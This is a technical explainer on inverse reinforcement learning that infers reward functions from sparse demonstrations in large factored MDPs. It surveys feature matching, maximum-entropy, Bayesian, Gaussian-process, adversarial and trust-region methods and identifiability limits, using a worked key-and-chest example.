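# Learning Reward Functions from Sparse Data in Large Markov Decision Processes

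## Inferring a reward from observed behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the goals of an agent, such as a driver, a foraging bee or a robot, from a record of its actions. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation. An algorithm then learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In IRL, the observer starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

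AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) links IRL to the study of revealed preferences, in which psychologists and economists infer what people want from what they choose. Those studies typically concern single choices, whereas IRL deals with long sequences of them. Economists also study choices that unfold over time, in a field called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this field and IRL have developed much the same mathematics.

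Inferring a reward is hard when there are few recorded runs and the world takes many variables to describe. An observer can then easily find a reward that fits the recorded behaviour, but that reward may still be wrong about which variables matter to the agent or how they matter.

### States, rewards and policies

Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics (the probability of each next state after an action) and a reward for each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

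Suppose an agent is in a room with a key and a locked chest. Twenty yes-or-no state variables describe the room, including "key in hand", "chest open" and "lamp lit", and a state gives a value to all twenty. At each step the agent takes one action, such as picking up the key, opening the chest, lighting the lamp or waiting. Its true reward, which the observer cannot see, depends only on "chest open". The reward is 1 for each step on which the chest is open and 0 otherwise.

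A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a run of states and actions, and the return of that run is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state on. Suppose γ is 0.9, picking up the key takes one step, opening the chest takes another, and the chest then stays open. The value when the chest is open is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. One step earlier, when the agent has the key, the value is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and one step before that it is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

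| Key in hand | Chest open | Reward now | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 8.1 |
| yes | no | 0 | 9 |
| no | yes | 1 | 10 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 10 |

Picking up the key earns no reward, but it raises the value from 8.1 to 9. A competent agent chooses by value, so it heads for the key as purposefully as it heads for the chest, and an observer sees only its movements.

### The original problem

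Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, raised the question of how to infer a reward from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated it formally, setting out to extract a reward function "given observed, optimal behavior". Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, framed the basic version as whether an observer, given an environment and an optimal policy, can deduce the reward that makes the policy optimal. By "environment" they mean an MDP without its reward.

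Ng and Russell worked through three cases. In the first, the observer knows the whole policy and writes the reward as a table with one entry per state. In the second, the observer still knows the whole policy, but there may be infinitely many states, so the reward has to be a weighted sum of features, which are numbers computed from the state. In the third, which is the case that arises in practice, the observer has only a finite set of recorded runs of states and actions, called demonstrations.

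For the first case they derived an exact test, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) sets out. Number the actions so that the policy always takes action 1. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities under that action, Pₐ the table under some other action a, and R the list of rewards, one per state. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

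in every state. The formula looks worse than it is. The part (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is just the list of state values under the observed policy, so the test asks whether the agent's action leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as any alternative would. In the room, with the chest shut and the key on the floor, picking up the key leads to a state worth 9 and waiting leads to one worth 8.1, so the true reward passes there. Unfortunately a reward of zero everywhere passes too, as do a great many others, and Ng and Russell already treated this ambiguity as the central difficulty.

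Most later work addresses a version of the problem that doesn't require a complete policy. As *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines it, the observer has the MDP without its reward, plus a set of demonstrations, and must find the reward that best explains them. The observer commonly assumes a form for the reward in advance. The simplest is the linear reward, R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ, where the φs are features and the ws are the weights to find. In the room, the twenty variables can be the features.

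### Why not just copy the behaviour?

Behaviour cloning skips the reward and trains a model to do whatever the agent did in each recorded state, without assuming that the agent has a goal. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe how a cloned policy's small errors carry it into states that the expert seldom or never visited, where it has nothing to imitate. In their example, a robot learns to drive quickly across a city from an expert's routes. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular junction, whereas a robot that has inferred a preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route through junctions the expert never used.

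The same reasoning applies when the world changes. If someone replaces the lock on the chest with a push-button, an agent that copies the old behaviour still fetches the key, while one that plans from the true reward pushes the button. In *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) give this as the motivation for the whole field, because someone who knows the rewards can forecast behaviour, possibly in a different environment.

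Economists want such forecasts to guide policy. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world. The tax has varied so little that past data contain almost no evidence of what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and computed how people with those preferences would behave under other rates. In their model, lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol left most citizens better off, increased tax revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

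Sometimes the observer wants to know the reward itself. Ng and Russell proposed IRL as a way to find out what a natural system is optimising, and lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging and birdsong as examples. With people, the aim may be to learn trade-offs that they can make but can't easily quantify. An example in The Gradient is deciding exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs. Barnes and colleagues (2024) used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a route reward with 360 million parameters. Rawat and Rust report that it improved route quality by 16 to 24%, and they believe it is the largest published real-world application of IRL.

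All these uses rest on Ng and Russell's claim that the reward is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task. The McGill slides list this claim as a presupposition, which seems right. It is plausible for the true reward, but the observer has only an estimate. If the estimate also rewards holding the key, the planner facing the push-button chest will still fetch the key, which the original agent would have no reason to do. Rawat and Rust make the general point that two rewards that imply identical behaviour in the observed environment can imply different behaviour in a new one. The case for learning a reward therefore depends heavily on correctly identifying what is rewarded.

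### What makes a world large

In this setting, "large" means that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so only a tiny fraction of them can be observed. For example, twenty yes-or-no variables give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states, and ten demonstrations of 50 steps visit at most 500 of them, or under 0.05%. Adding one more variable would double the number of states without making the demonstrations any longer.

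Larger MDPs also take more computation. Arora and Doshi note that a typical IRL method spends most of its running time solving the MDP for each candidate reward. According to Rawat and Rust, the number of operations in one pass of the standard calculation is proportional to the square of the number of states. In the room with the chest, a single pass would take about 1.1 trillion operations per action if any state could follow any other.

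Real environments rarely have so many dependencies, and factored MDPs exploit this. Koller and Parr (2000), in *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs*, describe a state by its variables and give each variable a rule by which its next value depends on only a few current ones. The chest's next condition depends on whether it is open now and whether the key is in hand, but not on the lamp. If each variable depends on at most three variables, including itself, then 8 probabilities per variable are enough, or 160 per action, instead of a table with a trillion entries. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, use the standard example of a computer network, where a machine's chance of failing depends on its own condition and that of the machines connected to it.

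The reward in a factored MDP has a similar shape. It is a sum of small terms, each involving one variable or a small cluster. How much this helps an observer depends on how small the terms are:

- An additive reward, with one term per variable, has 20 weights.
- Allowing every pair of variables to interact adds 190 more.
- An unrestricted reward has one number per state, all 1,048,576 of them.

With at most 500 visited states, estimating 20 unknowns looks manageable and estimating 210 looks ambitious. The unrestricted table has more than 2,000 unknowns for every state visited. These comparisons overstate how much evidence is available, because the 500 observations are far from independent. In all ten runs, for example, the agent picks up the key shortly before it opens the chest, and repeating this habit does not provide ten separate pieces of evidence. Restricting the form of the reward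 also limits the preferences it can express. An additive reward, for instance, cannot represent an agent that wants the chest open only when the lamp is lit.

Schnitzer and colleagues report that reinforcement learning methods built on factored structure often need exponentially fewer samples than methods that treat each state separately. They need fewer because they learn the dynamics piece by piece. To get a similar reduction in IRL, an observer has to assume that the unknown reward is also made of small pieces, and the dynamics do not show which pieces those are.

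### What an interpretable account has to state

For a reader who wants to understand the agent, a learned reward is interpretable if the reader can tell which variables enter it directly and the sign of each, meaning whether the agent seeks or avoids it. For a variable that takes many values, the reader also needs the shape of its effect. For example, a driver's reward might rise with speed up to the limit and fall beyond it, which a single weight on speed cannot express. Finally, the reader needs to know which variables interact, so that how much the agent values one depends on the setting of another.

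In the correct account of the room's reward, "chest open" has a positive sign, no variables interact, and the other nineteen variables have no effect. Each of those nineteen exclusions is a claim that can be wrong, though this is easy to overlook.

Learned reward functions are easier for a person to read when they have fewer parameters. Arora and Doshi describe a helicopter controller whose designers learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features. A person can read through 24 weights, but not through the 360 million parameters of a route-planning reward function, however good its routes are.

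The account of the reward must also stay separate from an account of the dynamics. In the room, "key in hand" influences "chest open", and "chest open" determines the reward. The first link is a property of the lock and would hold for an agent with any reward. The value function depends on both links. Koller and Parr warn that even when the dynamics and the reward both factor neatly, the value function generally does not, because it depends on every variable that influences the reward, directly or indirectly. In the table of values above, holding the key adds 0.9 to the value while the chest is shut and nothing once it is open, so the two variables interact in the value although they do not interact in the reward. Behaviour depends on value, so an observer who only notes which variables the agent responds to will list the key, and may well report an interaction that the reward does not contain.

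### Sparse data and sparse rewards

In this field, "sparse" commonly describes either data or rewards, and one can be sparse without the other. Sparse data means few observations, such as ten demonstrations in a world of a million states, and is a problem for the observer trying to infer the reward. Sparse rewards are zero almost everywhere. *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (2019) contrasts rewards that arrive only at milestones with continuous rewards that track progress towards the goal. Sparse rewards are mainly a problem for an agent learning by trial and error, which may wander for a long time before it receives any reward.

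The agent in the room receives a reward in half of all states, so the reward is not sparse in this sense. It would be sparse if the agent received the reward of 1 only at the moment of opening the chest. In both versions, the reward depends on very few variables. This property is distinct from sparsity and matters most for a readable account.

An observer may be unable to tell from an agent's behaviour whether picking up the key is itself rewarded. A designer who wants the agent to learn faster may add a small reward for picking it up. An account of the reward that leaves out the key is then wrong, yet the agent may behave exactly as it did before, fetching the key and opening the chest.

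An observer can also learn from data other than demonstrations. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) treats behaviour as one of several forms of feedback, and often a clumsy one, since a person who wants coffee at eight every morning can say so much more easily than they can demonstrate it by making coffee at eight for several days. Another form is a comparison, in which a person picks the better of two recorded runs. Comparisons can supply contrasts that the demonstrations lack. If the agent holds the key whenever the chest is open in all ten demonstrated runs, an observer can construct two runs in which the chest stays open throughout, one with the key in the agent's hand and one with it on the floor, and ask the person whose preferences are at issue which is better. If the person is indifferent, that is fairly direct evidence that the key earns no reward by itself.

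## How algorithms fit a reward to demonstrations

Many rewards fit any set of demonstrations, so an IRL algorithm needs a rule for choosing among them. The main families of algorithms differ in this rule and in the form the reward can take. Both choices affect what a reader can learn from the result. Most methods in use today descend from a handful published between 2004 and 2018.

### Matching feature totals

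Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from a simple property of linear rewards. Add up each feature along a run, discounting later steps as in the return, and average over many runs. This gives a list of feature totals, µ₁ to µₖ, and the expected return of the policy is just

w₁µ₁ + w₂µ₂ + … + wₖµₖ

Two policies with the same totals therefore earn the same return, whatever the weights are. An apprentice that reproduces the expert's totals will do as well as the expert without knowing the expert's weights. If the match is only approximate, with the two lists of totals within a distance ε of each other, the returns differ by at most ε under any weights whose absolute values sum to 1 or less.

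The algorithm keeps a collection of policies, which at first contains one arbitrary policy, and repeats three steps:

1. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy in the collection by the largest possible margin t. In symbols, maximise t subject to w·µ(expert) ≥ w·µ(j) + t for every policy j.
2. If t is no more than ε, stop.
3. Otherwise, solve the MDP for the reward with those weights, add the resulting optimal policy to the collection and go back to step 1.

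A simpler variant skips the optimisation in step 1 and sets the weights to the difference between the expert's totals and the closest match so far. Both versions provably stop after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

In the room with the locked chest, this procedure can match the expert's behaviour and still learn the wrong reward. Suppose the only features are "key in hand" and "chest open", and the expert picks up the key at once, opens the chest on the next step and never puts the key down. With γ at 0.9, the expert's discounted totals are 9 for the key and 8.1 for the chest. A starting policy that waits forever has totals of 0 and 0, so the first weights point in the direction (9, 8.1), which is (0.74, 0.67) after scaling to length 1. The best policy for that reward is to take the key, open the chest and keep holding the key. This matches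 the expert exactly, so the algorithm stops. The learned reward gives the key more weight than the chest, although the key's true weight is zero.

Abbeel and Ng were open about this. They point out that their guarantee covers performance only and that the algorithm may not recover the true reward. They tested it on a simulated motorway, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The algorithm had 15 features, and these are some of the weights behind the policies they selected:

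| Style | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer lanes further right | −0.077 | −0.044 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 | −0.004 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.234 | −0.110 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 | −0.006 |
| Right-lane nasty: stay off-road on the right, except to hit cars in the right lane | 0.108 | −0.000 | −0.049 | −0.067 | 0.059 | 0.056 |

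The collision weights have the right sign in all three rows, and Abbeel and Ng say that the weights generally make intuitive sense, but some details would mislead a reader. The nasty style has no preference about leaving the road, yet its weights include a substantial penalty for leaving it on the left, perhaps because there are no cars to hit there. In the last row, the right lane has a slightly higher weight than the off-road strip where the driver spent 71% of the time.

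A second experiment suggests that knowing the relevant variables in advance reduces the number of demonstrations an algorithm needs. Abbeel and Ng divided a grid of 16,384 cells into 64 regions and gave each region a one-in-ten chance of carrying a reward. Their algorithm approached the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied actions, and it needed fewer still when they specified which regions had rewards.

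Feature matching outputs a short list of signed weights, which is about as readable as a reward can be. However, the algorithm chooses those weights to separate the expert from the policies tried so far, so they may not describe what the expert wants.

### Soft-optimal agents and maximum entropy

Many policies can have the same feature totals, so matching the totals doesn't determine which one to choose. In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the most random of these policies, the one with the greatest causal entropy. They reasoned that choosing a less random policy would mean assuming regularities for which the totals give no evidence. The entropy of a policy in a state is −Σ π(a) log π(a), summed over the actions. It is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and 0.69 if it chooses between two actions with equal probability.

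The policy that results is soft-optimal. With Q(s,a) for the value of taking action a in state s and V(s) for the value of the state, it satisfies

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s)) / β)

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × (expected V of the next state)

V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s,a) / β)

The temperature β sets how randomly the agent acts. If one of two actions is worth 2 more than the other, the agent takes it with probability 0.98 at temperature 0.5, 0.88 at temperature 1 and 0.62 at temperature 4.

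Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the fitting problem as a contest between a reward and a policy:

minimise over r, maximise over π: (return of π under r) − (return of the demonstrations under r) + β × (entropy of π)

For any candidate reward, the inner maximisation finds the soft-optimal policy, and the loss measures how far the demonstrations fall short of it. The outer minimisation searches for the reward that minimises this loss. For a linear reward, the gradient of the loss is the model's feature totals minus the agent's. If the agent's total for the open chest is 8.1 and the model's is 5.1, a step of size 0.1 raises the weight on the chest by 0.3. The weights stop changing when the totals match. The loss is convex, so gradient steps cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

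Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, with unlimited data, this is the same as choosing the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. With a finite sample, the two agree only if the dynamics are deterministic. When chance affects the next state, the likelihood gains a correction term and is no longer convex in general. An earlier form of maximum entropy IRL has a related problem. It makes the probability of a whole run proportional to the exponential of its total reward, which treats a lucky outcome as though the agent had chosen it. The later version is called "causal" because each action depends only on what has already happened.

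Economists reached the same formula from different assumptions. *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (Zeng, Hong and Garcia, 2024) describes an agent that always takes the best action but whose reward includes random terms that the observer can't see. If those terms follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, the agent's choice probabilities are exactly the soft-optimal ones. The same fitted reward can therefore describe an agent that makes mistakes or one that acts for reasons the observer can't see.

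In the room, the agent's randomness helps the observer tell whether the agent values the key itself. Suppose the agent can also drop the key. Once the chest is open, a soft-optimal agent that cares only about the chest is as likely to drop the key as to do anything else. A model that rewards holding the key predicts that the agent will keep it, so the model's expected total for the key will be too high and the gradient will lower the key's weight. This only works if the demonstrations continue for long enough after the chest opens.

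As with feature matching, the result is one signed weight per feature, but these weights also predict how often the agent will take each action. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that two sets of weights produce identical behaviour exactly when the loss has no curvature along the line between them. An observer can therefore check the curvature at the fitted weights to find combinations of weights that the behaviour does not determine.

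### A probability for each candidate reward

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that demonstrations usually contain too little information to single out one reward. They give the example of a four-state MDP in which a high reward in any one of three states would explain the same policy. Their algorithm returns a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single answer. It starts from a prior, which says how plausible each reward was before seeing any behaviour, and multiplies it by the likelihood of each recorded action:

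P(a | s, R) = exp(αQ*(s,a)) / Z

Here Z makes the probabilities sum to 1, and α expresses confidence in the agent's competence, like 1/β in the soft-optimal formula. Unlike that formula, this one uses the ordinary optimal value Q*, so the agent may make a mistake now, but the value of each action is calculated as if the agent will make none later.

Suppose an agent can either pick up a key or wait at the start of each of five runs, and it picks up the key every time. Under reward A, the agent is rewarded for an open chest, and picking up the key is worth 2 more than waiting. At temperature 1, the probability of picking up the key in each run is then e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88. Under reward B the key is useless, so the probability is 0.5. The probability of all five choices is 0.88⁵ = 0.53 under A and 0.5⁵ = 0.031 under B, a ratio of about 17 to 1 in favour of A.

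Reward C gives points for an open chest and for daylight outside, which the agent can't influence. Daylight adds the same amount to the value of both actions, so the gap between them is still 2 and C predicts the same choices as A.

| Reward | Prior | Probability of the five choices | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: open chest | 1/3 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| B: key useless | 1/3 | 0.031 | 0.03 |
| C: open chest and daylight | 1/3 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

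Another five choices of the same kind would almost eliminate B, but A and C would remain equally probable however many choices the observer recorded. The choices also can't distinguish A from any other reward that gives the same action values in the states the agent visited, whatever rewards it assigns elsewhere. Only the prior can separate such rewards, so if the observer thought A three times as plausible as C at the start, A will still be three times as plausible at the end.

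The calculation also treats the five choices as independent, which Ramachandran and Amir justify by assuming a fixed policy. If the agent is repeating a habit, 17 to 1 overstates the evidence.

The prior is therefore a natural way to express beliefs about which variables matter. Ramachandran and Amir suggested a Laplace prior, which concentrates rewards near zero, for problems in which most states are unimportant. For adventure games with variables such as "has key" and "door locked", they used a prior that favors similar rewards for states that differ in only one variable. With this prior, their method recovered the rewards more accurately than with priors that treated every state separately.

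Other methods also assume priors, although their designers may not have described them that way. Ramachandran and Amir showed that when the observer knows the whole policy, Ng and Russell's original algorithm gives the most probable reward under a Laplace prior. Choi and Kim (2011) extended this idea by showing that most earlier IRL algorithms find the most probable reward under some choice of prior and likelihood.

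A posterior shows how uncertain each part of the reward is, which a single list of weights does not, but it takes some care to summarise. Ramachandran and Amir prove that planning with the average reward minimises the expected loss from choosing a wrong policy. In their four-state example, though, the average reward would be moderate in all three candidate states, which is not one of the explanations the observer was considering. To learn what the agent values, a reader needs to see the separate explanations and their probabilities.

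### Rewards as smooth surfaces

A weighted sum can't represent a preference for driving fast except near a police car unless someone supplies that combination as a feature. Levine, Koltun and Popović, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, let the reward be almost any smooth function of the features. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs. The method learns the reward at a set of reference points, typically the states in the demonstrations, and interpolates everywhere else. It maximises the sum of two terms:

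log P(demonstrations | reward) + log P(values at the reference points, settings of the process)

The first term is the maximum entropy likelihood, and the second favours simple surfaces. What counts as "nearby" depends on a kernel, which gives the covariance between the rewards of two states x and y:

k(x, y) = b × exp(−½ Σ λᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²)

Each feature has its own relevance λᵢ, which the algorithm learns from the data. A feature with relevance 0 has no effect on the reward. If two states differ only in whether the lamp is lit, and the lamp's relevance is 0, the kernel treats them as the same state, so they must have the same reward. If the lamp's relevance is 4, the correlation between their rewards is only e⁻² ≈ 0.14, so the rewards can differ widely.

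That statement depends partly on a correction to the algorithm. In ordinary regression, the data limit how simple the surface can become. Here the algorithm sets the reward values itself, so it could increase the second term without limit by setting relevances to zero and flattening the reward. To prevent this, Levine and colleagues added noise to the positions of the reference points and a penalty on settings that tie those points too closely together. Both affect how readily the method drops a variable.

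Levine and colleagues report that, in a simulated driving task with human demonstrations, the learned reward function correctly penalised speeding near police, while two earlier methods did not capture this relationship accurately. Nobody had to specify the interaction between speed and police proximity in advance.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, Qiao and Beling (2012) designed a variant for state spaces much larger than the data. They turn each observation into a set of comparisons in which the agent prefers the action it took to each alternative, and they fit a separate reward function for each action. Their kernel uses the same scale for all features, so it smooths the reward but doesn't rank the features by importance.

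In Levine and colleagues' version, the list of relevances shows which variables enter the reward. The relevances have no sign, so a reader has to plot the reward surface to find out whether the agent seeks or avoids something. This is easy with two variables, but with twenty a reader can only plot slices of the surface, which may not show an interaction.

### Neural rewards and discriminators

Neural networks can represent more complicated rewards, and the usual way to train them on demonstrations is adversarial. One network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from those of a policy in training. The policy meanwhile learns to produce pairs that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. As *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) sets out, the discriminator D maximises

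(average of log D over the expert's pairs) + (average of log(1 − D) over the policy's pairs)

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, uses log D as the policy's reward, where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. Suppose a pair makes up 3% of the expert's behaviour and 1% of the policy's. An ideal discriminator gives it D = 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, which is above average, so the policy learns to visit it more often. Once the policy matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere and every action gets the same reward, so the discriminator can no longer be used to identify the expert's preferences. *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Diwan, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) calls such rewards local because they indicate only how to correct the current policy.

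Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), from Fu and colleagues in 2018, aims to leave a usable reward behind. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes its loop: run the policy, train the discriminator to classify the two sources of data, compute the reward log D − log(1 − D), and improve the policy on that reward. The important change is inside the discriminator, which has the form

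D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

where f is a neural network and π(a|s) is the current policy's probability for the action. The reward in the loop then works out as f − log π(a|s). It still goes flat when the policy matches the expert, but f does not. At that point f equals log π(a|s), which for a soft-optimal agent at temperature 1 is Q(s,a) − V(s), the advantage of the action.

An advantage depends on future rewards as well as the immediate one. In the room, picking up the key has a higher advantage than waiting, so f is higher for picking up the key even if the reward isn't. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward for the state and a potential-shaping term, which is supposed to account for the part of f that comes from future rewards. Diwan and colleagues still describe AIRL's reward as entangled with the policy learned alongside it.

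Either method produces a network with thousands of parameters or more, and no single parameter corresponds to a variable. A reader can compute the reward for any situation, but needs separate tests to find out which inputs the reward depends on.

### Why large state spaces are expensive

Most of these methods have to solve the MDP again for each candidate reward. Feature matching does this in every round, and Abbeel and Ng ran their driving experiments for 30 rounds. Maximum entropy methods need the soft-optimal policy's feature totals for every gradient step, and the Gaussian process methods need action values for every change to the reward surface. *Walking The Values In Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and Gatsis, 2024) identifies the same bottleneck in standard Bayesian IRL, which has to plan again at every step. Zeng and colleagues call this repeated solving a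 nested loop and consider it intractable in high dimensions.

Bayesian methods must also explore a huge space of rewards. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through this space, moving to a neighbouring reward with a probability that depends on how the posterior probabilities of the two rewards compare. To save computation, it keeps the current policy and revises it only when the new reward makes some other action better. Their bound on the number of steps still grows with the square of the number of states, and for the room that square is again about 1.1 trillion. They tested the algorithm on problems with at most 1,000 states.

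Bajgar and colleagues sample possible action values and compute rewards from them, rather than the reverse. This avoids the planning needed to compute action values from a reward and takes only one step of arithmetic per action. They tested their sampler against PolicyWalk on several control tasks.

Algorithms can also reduce computation by estimating quantities from simulated runs instead of calculating them for every state. A few hundred runs of a policy give a reasonable estimate of its feature totals, whether the world has a thousand states or a trillion. Function approximation reduces computation further by replacing the table of values with a network that generalises from visited states to unvisited ones. However, errors in the network's values carry over into the fitted reward, and most guarantees no longer strictly apply.

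Some economists avoid the inner loop by first estimating the policy from the data and then solving for a reward that would produce it. According to Zeng and colleagues, the result can be badly biased when the policy estimate is poor, which is likely when most states have few or no observations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification And A Few Regressions* (2025) returns to this approach and shows that, for soft-optimal agents, a classifier that predicts actions and a few rounds of regression are enough to find the most likely reward. The classifier still has to be accurate, so sparse data seems likely to cause the same problem.

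Zeng and colleagues propose a single loop that alternates one improvement to the policy with one gradient step on the reward. They prove that the number of steps needed to get within ε of a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, is proportional to 1/ε². For linear rewards, the algorithm approaches the most likely reward, but for neural rewards, a stationary point may not be the best one.

### Local policy updates

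GAIL and AIRL also avoid solving the MDP in full, because they update the policy for only a few steps between discriminator updates. Diwan and colleagues attribute the instability of adversarial training to this shortcut, since the policy is never optimal for the current reward. Their method, Trust Region IRL, keeps the short policy updates and then adjusts the reward to fit the policy.

Each round begins by training a classifier to estimate how much more often the expert takes each action in each state than the policy does. The log of that ratio, multiplied by a constant β, is blended into the old reward:

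provisional reward = (1 − ε) × old reward + ε × β log(expert frequency / policy frequency)

The algorithm then improves the policy under the provisional reward, but only within a trust region, which limits how far the policy may move from the previous one. Diwan and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is exactly soft-optimal for a different reward, although a partly optimized policy normally isn't optimal for any particular reward. This different reward comes from the same formula with a smaller step, ε/(1 + η), where η measures how strongly the trust region restricted the policy's change.

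Suppose the old reward for some action is 0, the new term is 2 and ε is 0.5. The provisional reward is 1. If η turns out to be 4, the corrected step is 0.5/5 = 0.1, and the algorithm records a reward of 0.2. Its policy is already optimal for that reward.

The proof relies on the previous policy being optimal for the previous reward. Staying close to that policy is then equivalent to keeping some of the old reward, apart from a potential-shaping term that doesn't change the optimal policy. Since every round ends with a reward and a policy that is optimal for it, the next round can start from them without solving anything in full. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) has a similar aim and presents a non-adversarial method in which each update is guaranteed to make the demonstrations more likely.

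Diwan and colleagues compared their method, Trust Region IRL, with adversarial and other methods on eight simulated tasks, including a running cheetah, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. Most tasks had 30 demonstrations, and each method had 20 training runs per task. On a scale where the expert scores about 1, the aggregate score was 0.79 for Trust Region IRL, 0.33 for GAIL and 0.17 for AIRL. A version of Trust Region IRL that follows the theory more closely scored 0.63 and did poorly on the humanoid. Trust Region IRL used more memory, an average of 7.6 gigabytes against 1.1 for GAIL and 1.3 for AIRL, and took longer to train.

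They also tested the rewards separately from the policies, which is more relevant to what the methods have learned. They froze each reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch, first under the original dynamics and then under altered ones, such as an ant-like robot with disabled front legs. For these tests they used a version of their method whose reward is linear in a set of learned features. Diwan and colleagues report these scores, with Trust Region IRL first and AIRL second in each cell:

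| Task | Original training | New agent, same dynamics | New agent, altered dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | 1.03 / 0.45 | 0.98 / 0.35 | 0.96 / 0.06 (maze flipped) |
| Ant | 0.91 / 0.59 | 0.63 / 0.10 | 0.89 / 0.42 (front legs disabled) |
| Half-cheetah | 0.83 / 0.39 | 0.70 / 0.08 | 0.63 / 0.16 (headwind); 0.30 / −0.10 (Mars gravity) |
| Hopper | 0.49 / 0.68 | 0.36 / 0.12 | not tested |

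AIRL did better in the original training on the hopper, but its rewards were of little use to a new agent even when nothing else had changed. One would expect this if the reward works mainly as a correction to the policy it was trained with. Oddly, both methods score higher on the disabled ant than on retraining with the intact one, so comparisons between methods are safer than comparisons between columns. The designers of the winning method also produced these results, although they say they tuned every method separately for each task.

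A reward that transfers well can still be hard to interpret. Trust Region IRL normally produces a neural network, as adversarial methods do. The designer can also restrict the reward to chosen inputs, and Diwan and colleagues suggest forward speed, torso height and effort for a walking humanoid. The reader then knows that nothing else affects the reward, but only because the designer excluded everything else beforehand. On a small grid with a known true reward, the method reproduced the expert's policy exactly and the reward almost exactly. The remaining difference was in when the agent receives reward, for instance on reaching a goal or on the way to it. Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that their method shares this limitation with earlier ones.

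## What behaviour can reveal about the reward, even with unlimited data

Suppose the observer has seen the agent act in every state often enough to know the exact probability of each action there. The observer also knows the dynamics, the discount factor, and that the agent is soft-optimal at temperature β. Many different rewards would still explain the behaviour equally well, so no algorithm can choose between them from the behaviour alone.

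### All the rewards that explain a policy

Solving the soft-optimal formula, π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s)) / β), for the reward gives

r(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

Here E[V(s′)] is the expected value of the next state. The observer knows π but not V. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that the policy puts no constraint on V. If any function of the state is substituted for V, the formula gives a reward under which the observed policy is soft-optimal and that function is the value function. This is because r + γE[V(s′)] then equals β log π(a|s) + V(s), so the soft value of the state is V(s) + β log Σ π(a|s). The second term is zero because the probabilities sum to 1.

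With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state must sum to 1. This leaves one number per state undetermined. In the room with twenty yes-or-no variables and four actions, the reward has 4,194,304 unknowns and the policy provides 3,145,728 numbers, which leaves 1,048,576 undetermined.

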